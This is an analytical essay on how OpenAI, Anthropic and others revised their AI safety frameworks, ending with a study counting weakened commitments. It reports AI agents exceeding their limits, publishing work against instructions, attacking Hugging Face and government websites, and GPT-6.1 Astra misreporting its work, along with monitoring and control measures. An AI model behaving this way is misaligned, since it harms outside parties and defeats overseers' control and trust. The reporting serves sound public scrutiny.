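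Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since fine-tuning takes time and the company wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. But it did not give a reason in its announcement, so outsiders could not assess it. The clause about rivals seemed more alarming at first, but OpenAI included conditions and an explanation.

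ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it covered the danger from misaligned models used inside the company. But the review also concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows, and reached the conclusion stated in their title. The framework's rules on who decides support that conclusion. A group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

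### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The third level, ASL-3, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and measures against theft of the model's weights (its parameters). Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever a model needed safeguards that the company did not yet have in place.

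The promise always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that posed a serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards in response, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

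Anthropic had revised the policy close to a threshold before. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's filters, and much less from the few employees capable of stealing the model.

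That is a good reason as far as weapons are concerned. But Karnofsky writes that some people had thought Anthropic was aiming to stop such insiders, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. When a company narrows a requirement just before it applies, outsiders can hardly tell whether the company is correcting the requirement or failing to meet it.

### What replaced the pause

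On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or release | Weigh risks against benefits and publish the reasoning |
| Safeguards for far more capable models | Required of Anthropic | Mostly recommended to the whole industry |
| Rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a clear lead |
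| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Full review required in narrow circumstances |

The new Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must describe how much risk remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If its argument depends on rivals being dangerous too, it must compare itself with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must then approve the report.

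Anthropic could therefore report that its models are dangerous and release them anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm the public and governments as much as a pause would.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals such as better security and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two of the goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which it did by choosing two projects and starting work on them. Starting the projects shows effort, but it doesn't yet make any model harder to steal.

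Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publish their comments. Anthropic must commission a review only if a model could double the pace of AI progress and the company has redacted so much of the report that the public cannot assess its conclusions. Karnofsky would have preferred to require reviews in more cases. He explains that suitable reviewers are hard to find, since many candidates have ties to Anthropic's staff, and that the company was already arranging a voluntary review of its first report.

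Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz points out that neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He also objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether its arguments are strong.

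Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could lower if others were careless. Williams and Freund observe that it now starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if others are careful.

### Whether the standard fell

Anthropic kept every safeguard it was already using and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It loosened only its future requirements for itself. For example, protecting model weights against theft by governments changed from a future requirement for Anthropic to a recommendation for the industry.

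But Anthropic did change how much risk it would accept. Under the old policy, it aimed to keep the risk from its own models below an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Suppose that level were a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that Anthropic's next model posed a 2% risk and a rival's 5%. Anthropic would have had to stop or openly use the exception in its policy. Under version 3.0, it may go ahead if it believes the benefits outweigh the risk and explains why. This is a lower standard for Anthropic's own models, though Anthropic argues that the world may still be safer as a result.

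In version 3.0, Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks covered, along with hacking, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. The company did not mention this in its announcement, and in its change log it described the new version only as a "comprehensive rewrite". Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may consider these risks unlikely to become catastrophic. Anthropic could have given its reason in a sentence. Unannounced changes like this one are hard to defend even when they are right, because readers can't judge them without first finding them.

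### What Anthropic learned from two years of use

Anthropic (2026) reported that its old policy had made it develop stronger safeguards. Karnofsky writes that stopping jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) took work from many teams with different priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have done it so well without a public requirement. The requirement was ambitious, but the company could meet it.

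The thresholds worked less well. By 2025 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

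Karnofsky also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because concluding otherwise could have forced a very damaging pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He adds that the policy's focus on model weight theft may have drawn effort away from duller security work that would protect against more threats.

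On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and this requirement. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it was not simply avoiding the subject.

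This experience is a good argument against writing precise thresholds years ahead, but a much weaker one against stopping. Anthropic had already handled ambiguity cautiously in May 2025 by applying ASL-3 because it could not show that the risk was low. It could also have relieved the pressure on its staff by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### Competition as a reason

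In version 3.0, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

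Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured growth over safety rules. It cited the research institute RAND, which says protection against the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky writes that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not new. Experience can justify the Risk Reports, the roadmap and the more flexible thresholds, but his argument for dropping the commitment to pause depends on competition. He accepts that slowing down to secure the models might be a good idea if the rest of the industry did the same. The pressure on risk assessments had a similar source, since a pause would have been much less damaging if competitors had paused too.

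The competitive argument has some force. One company's pause prevents little harm if others build the same thing, as OpenAI found when more than five groups copied GPT-2 within months. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity, and that the public would see it as a false alarm. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

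Companies will nearly always be able to make this argument. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but a growing industry will usually include a less careful company. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of being careful, all four would be careful about 41% of the time. OpenAI's clause has a similar weakness, so one careless company could give both OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to accept more risk.

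Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should push harder than it did for regulation, the obvious remedy if competition is the problem. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint more sharply, saying that Anthropic's leaders spent years avoiding a frank public account of the danger and then cited the lack of political will.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the "central pledge" of its safety policy. Kaplan denied that it was a U-turn. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

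Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which an employee scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear, and argues that Anthropic benefited from being believed, especially when recruiting people who worried about AI. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and prefers the new policy, agrees that the company's text and many of its employees' statements made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they were, which he calls poor judgement.

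Habryka nevertheless thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. Both think Anthropic should still lose some trust. This seems right, because if companies lost nothing by breaking a promise, nobody would have reason to believe the next one.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and later used the exception. They think it did better to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting, and they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

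Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also welcomed the reports. He told TIME he was concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without a single moment that sets off an alarm. The old thresholds were often arbitrary, but they provided such a moment.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause even where the policy did not require it to. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This tightened the policy, since the company could no longer choose its reviewers alone. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons so that it depended on whether a model could replace scarce human experts.

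Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, required the company to disclose each redaction in its public Risk Reports. But it also let Anthropic show the complete reports to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's explanation, that a growing company needs to keep sensitive information within smaller groups, was reasonable. The change still weakened a safeguard, because Anthropic had been relying on employees to object if the public version left out too much.

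Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated AI research in April and July. This threshold matters more than the other definitions because it determines when Anthropic must commission outside reviews and when its promises about competitors apply. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI could plausibly have doubled the rate of progress.

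Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, models improve ninefold by Anthropic's measure. At double that rate, they would make two years' progress in one and improve 81-fold.

Anthropic also decided that the acceleration test would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady, because it thinks the threshold should capture runaway acceleration. But an AI system that does most of a company's research could sabotage that research even if overall progress is steady. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate threshold, which requires it to describe the danger but does not trigger the outside review.

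Anthropic published each new version with an explanation, and the threshold is difficult to define. But it has been redefining the threshold as its models get closer to reaching it, so outsiders should watch this definition especially closely.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Until 2025, a company could rewrite its safety framework without explaining the changes. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since introduced requirements to disclose them.

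| Rules | What a company must do when it changes its framework |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Record how and why the framework changed, and give the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |

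The two state laws apply to the largest developers. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code does not require them to publish every framework in full, so the AI Office may see more than the public does.

These duties would expose many unannounced changes, but they do not prevent a company from lowering its standard. California requires the company to justify a change, but does not require the new rule to be as safe as the old one. It also lets the company explain a change to its framework up to 30 days after making it, when the model may already be on sale. Anthropic's voluntary rule is stricter on timing, since the company promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

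A waiting period would better protect promises made in advance. If a company could apply looser rules only to models whose training began after it published those rules, it could not rewrite a threshold for a model that had just crossed it. The company could still correct a mistake for later models, and it could tighten its rules immediately.

Companies can also keep the legally required document separate from the one that explains their safety policy to the public. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Outsiders therefore have to follow both documents. A company that loosens only the voluntary one may have no legal duty to justify the change, even if that document contains its best-known promises.

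OpenAI also has a governance document separate from the Preparedness Framework, which it said in August 2026 it planned to rewrite. The separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists harmful manipulation as a risk, including influence operations and election interference. The EU code requires its signatories to assess that risk, so OpenAI can no longer drop it as easily as it dropped persuasion in April 2025.

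## OpenAI's 2026 models: limited access, pauses and a cancelled release

In 2026 OpenAI's agents did harm outside the company while OpenAI was still testing them, although the case for iterative deployment is based on the assumption that the risk begins at release. The company responded with stricter monitoring, pauses in training and a cancelled release.

### A trial inside the company

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and let some of its staff use it under monitoring. In July OpenAI reported that the model sometimes exceeded the limits set for it, and once published its work outside the company against instructions. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this tendency.

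OpenAI withdrew access, rebuilt its safeguards and turned the failures into new tests. Its models had retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained them to retain instructions better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something no user would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user to review it.

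OpenAI tested the safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI concluded that iterative deployment had worked because it had found the gaps before giving more people access. Its account partly supports this, since internal use revealed a fault that the tests had missed and the company could withdraw the model at once. But OpenAI published no detection rates, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 50% or from 50% to 95%.

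Rerunning old failures also reveals little about new ones. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, from September, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. OpenAI has partly answered this by reporting that models that improved on tests built from real incidents also behaved more safely in use, but it gave no figures for that either.

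OpenAI's conclusion is also hard to refute, because any fault that is caught can be taken as evidence that testing works or, if the tests missed it and it was found in use, that iterative deployment works. The clearest evidence against the conclusion would be a model that did serious harm outside the company before anyone could pause it, and this happened the same month.

### Harm during a test

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking ability. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

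OpenAI had not released these models, so a stricter usage policy or a slower launch would have made no difference. But the company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging by later tests, the safeguards it already had on its public products would have prevented the attack. The public was therefore better protected from the models OpenAI sold than from those it was still testing.

A company can have a legitimate reason to test a model without its safeguards, because it can't find out the worst the model can do while the safeguards make it refuse. But the test environment then has to contain the model, and someone has to monitor the test as it runs.

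OpenAI had learned from internal use that its models needed closer monitoring, but it had not yet extended that monitoring to all the work in which models could use tools. The company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs.

### The August pause

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
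|---|---|
| 20 July | Reported the trouble with its long-running model |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a model called Astra |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training and a plan to rewrite its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of 21 September | Paused training of its most advanced models |
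| 28 September | Confirmed that it had called off GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Under the April 2025 framework, a Critical rating required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

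OpenAI continued the training and tests on Astra that met its new security rules, and kept many others on hold until they did. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it looked to smaller runs for more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause may have followed from the framework, in which case OpenAI kept a promise made in advance when doing so had become difficult, a test that Anthropic's promise to pause never faced. It may instead have been an attempt to repair the damage from the attack.

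The dates suggest that the attack was an important reason for the pause. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, the pause began by 4 August, about two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the attack to secure its training systems. The early test results on Astra may also have contributed, but the framework was probably not the only cause.

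The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, a less powerful OpenAI model. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At that speed, they could have stopped the 60-hour attack on Hugging Face about an hour after the first flag, if the system had flagged it.

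OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. The company will therefore have a continuing reason to cut it back, especially after a long period without incidents.

OpenAI also decided it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and covers training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. It also reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. A framework that assumes tests are harmless would therefore be out of date at either company.

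### Two ways to limit access

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

OpenAI argued that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had filters and account checks to catch some of the requests Astra failed to refuse. In simulations based on the July attack, Sol without its usual safeguards targeted surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement, but the test was modelled on a failure OpenAI already knew about.

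OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. With Astra, it staged access to the model's abilities instead. The public could use Astra, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more people who defend computer systems through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic had been stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, restricting the release of the model itself. This is easier to enforce because it doesn't require a filter that can tell a defender's request from an attacker's. But it also means that few people can benefit from the model or discover its ordinary faults, such as flattery or bad medical advice. OpenAI's approach avoids this problem but relies on a filter that skilled attackers have good reason to try to defeat.

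OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and said it would adjust them over time, in line with Altman's principle of starting cautiously. Before the launch, it gave test results on the attacks the safeguards miss but did not say how often they stop harmless work.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. But it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

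Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between these faults and "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. The long-running model from July had a similar problem. A model that keeps trying after a setback is more useful, but the setback may be a limit that someone set on purpose.

Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, thought the model was simply a faulty product and showed no sign of a new tendency to go rogue. He gave OpenAI credit for not shipping it. He also acknowledged that these faults could be disastrous for people who let such models run their computers.

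OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra better than the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users. After that update, it promised to let problems such as deception block a launch. It kept the promise in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's October launch with only days or weeks to go. The setback was bearable because OpenAI already had a new model to sell. GPT-6 Astra had come out on 3 September, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

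Outsiders could not tell how close the decision had been. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. If a company publishes neither its release standard nor how a model measured against it, it can lower the standard for the next model without anyone noticing.

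### GPT-6.2 and the missing framework

Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It cut Astra's prices for developers but tightened its safeguards against hacking, and warned that these might hinder some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). OpenAI rated both models Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical risks. It also rated Astra High for its ability to speed up AI research, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

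OpenAI had apparently not published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December. Its safety announcements between 7 October and 9 November include a revised Model Spec but no new framework. The GPT-6.2 System Card of 17 November still assesses the models by the High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI has published partial substitutes. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies make. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to put its practices into rules.

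A few months is not long to write such a document, and a rushed one could be worse than none. But OpenAI has meanwhile released at least three models that it rates Critical, starting with GPT-6 Astra, and approved them under a framework it plans to replace. Its current practice also seems stricter than that framework. This is better than the reverse, but OpenAI could later drop many of the new safeguards without breaking its framework, and outsiders would have no old text to compare with the new one.

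### Experts, sceptics and a shortage of computing power

The experts who commented on the cancellation mostly approved of it and wanted more than voluntary restraint. Barez called it "great news" but asked for independent oversight of such decisions. Baronchelli found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, the most doubtful of them, said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change follows, and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

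Other commentators were suspicious. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a "double-pause" at OpenAI in September. Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with rival companies, and OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing power.

A company in that position gives up less by pausing, since it can use the computing power not needed for training to serve paying customers. This might help explain the late September pause. It does not explain the August pause well, since that came before Astra's launch, and it does not explain why OpenAI would cancel a finished model.

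*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The timing was also convenient, because OpenAI had good reason to publicise its restraint after that disclosure. But cancelling a launch costs money, so it is better evidence of restraint than a statement about pacing.

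### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He is asking the court to impose penalties and order changes.

Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

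These are allegations, and the figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The claim of foreseeability matters because the argument for learning by deployment justifies taking a risk when nobody could have known better beforehand. OpenAI's own July account weakens this defence. The company knew from its internal trial that a persistent model might work around its limits, and it had seen the results of one failure spread outside the company. It might reply that hundreds of agents attacking another company together was a different kind of event. Baronchelli's research gives that reply some support, since it found that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of single agents do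 not predict. But by the same reasoning, OpenAI should have been especially careful when it ran hundreds of agents at once.

### Whether limited access can replace public release

A small trial limits harm largely by limiting exposure, which also limits what the company can find out. This makes it harder to contain the harm and preserve the learning than defenders of limited access suggest. If a serious failure happens once in 10,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it. The company would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A public service with a million sessions a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

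OpenAI's changes since July are valuable mainly because a good monitor lets the company block an attempt and still learn from it. The changes need to apply during training and testing as well as internal use, since a model with Critical hacking ability can do serious damage at any of these stages.

Critics reply that limited access removes the public feedback and scrutiny that justified releasing models early. How much feedback is lost depends on the danger. Ordinary users quickly noticed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which a trial among AI researchers might never have exposed. But a few security experts with full access can probably find more hacking risks than millions of ordinary users. OpenAI similarly learned about GPT-2's dangers from partners who had early access to the model.

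The loss of scrutiny is more serious. Anyone can post evidence of a chatbot misbehaving in public, but outsiders learn of an agent misbehaving inside OpenAI only if the company reports it or a victim, such as Hugging Face, notices. On the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It could replace much of the lost scrutiny if the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

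The last step in OpenAI's original argument was giving society time to adapt, which outside assessors cannot do. Bonta claims that the models OpenAI is now developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. If so, schools, employers and legislators are adapting to systems much less advanced than the ones they will soon face. Releasing dangerous models sooner to close that gap would be reckless, but OpenAI could narrow it by regularly publishing what its unreleased models can do and how they have failed, beginning with a full account of the 80 incidents.

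## How often safety rules are loosened, and how people judge it

The disputes over ChatGPT, Grok and the safety frameworks became known because somebody objected, so they cannot show how often companies loosen their rules. Estimating that requires comparing every published version of a set of rules and counting the changes. Zhu (2026) did this for safety frameworks in *Silent Revision*. The results may not apply to usage policies or rules for model behaviour, because companies revise those for different reasons than they revise safety frameworks.

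### How Zhu counted the changes

Twelve companies have published the kind of safety framework that developers promised at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version and each company's own account of its changes. Seven of the companies had revised their frameworks at least once, making 19 revisions in total. Zhu traced 12 of them. Anthropic had published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for five of the other seven.

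Zhu counted commitments, meaning any statements that bind the company to a practice, however loosely, from "must" to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Rewording counted as a change only if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu classed it as weakened. Zhu put commitments with no counterpart in the older version in a separate category.

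Zhu then judged whether someone who read only the company's change log or announcement would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

### Three quarters of changes, or about half

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The result doesn't depend on any one company, since the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out. Leaving out the changes that went both ways lowers it to 70%.

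| Company | Revisions traced | Existing commitments changed | Share weakened, removed or moved | New commitments added | Changes and additions not clearly announced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 88% | 48 | 62% |
| xAI | 4 | 66 | 65% | 22 | no account published |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 59% | 19 | 63% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 94% | 10 | 57% |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 46% | 57 | 67% |
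| Naver | 1 | 15 | 73% | 9 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 69% | 8 | 86% |

The 75% figure excludes 173 additions. Counting all of them as strengthenings would lower the weakening share to 48%, but that is probably too generous, because a company may add a weak commitment to replace a strong one it removed. Excluding them all is too harsh. A new protection usually arrives as a new sentence, so a company that dropped one promise and made two better ones would appear only to have weakened its framework.

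The 75% is therefore a good estimate of how often companies weaken, remove or move an old promise when they change it, but a poor estimate of whether frameworks as a whole are getting weaker. Companies weakened, removed or moved about 43% of the commitments in older versions of their frameworks, strengthened about 14%, and left the rest materially unchanged. The 43% should worry anyone who relied on a particular promise, even if the company adds other promises later.

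The count also gives every change the same weight. It includes one weakening for Microsoft, which used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It also includes one for Meta, which used to say that it would not release a model it rated as high risk and now says that it may deploy one if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Zhu also does not try to separate corrections from lowered standards. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened both when a company drops a useless test and when it drops a useful test because its new model failed it.

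### What companies tell their readers

Zhu found that companies did not clearly announce 64% of all changes, including additions. That share includes changes for which the company mentioned the general subject but did not say what had changed or in which direction. Companies did not mention 30% of changes at all.

Describing a rule change vaguely can mislead readers as much as omitting it. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research as progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. It later removed the dates and the example of twice as fast, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Microsoft mentioned in its change log that it was "adjusting" how often it would review its framework, but didn't say that the reviews would become less frequent.

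The companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, which is the finding most damaging to them. Zhu considers two explanations. The first draws on Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and described organisations so specialised that nobody in them sees everything that has changed. In such a company, the people who write the change log record the changes they meant to make but miss many others, both weakenings and strengthenings. The second, from research on organisational hypocrisy, is that organisations advertise what they add and keep quiet about what they loosen. Zhu thinks the gap fits the second explanation better, but does not infer that anyone intended it.

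The gap of 18 percentage points between weakenings and strengthenings depends on how changes are counted. It almost disappears if a vague mention counts as a mention, because companies said nothing at all about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Most of the gap exists because companies were more often vague about weakenings. If additions count as strengthenings, the gap shrinks to 10 points, because companies also failed to announce 62% of additions clearly, although they had good reason to publicize them. Careless record-keeping could explain much of this.

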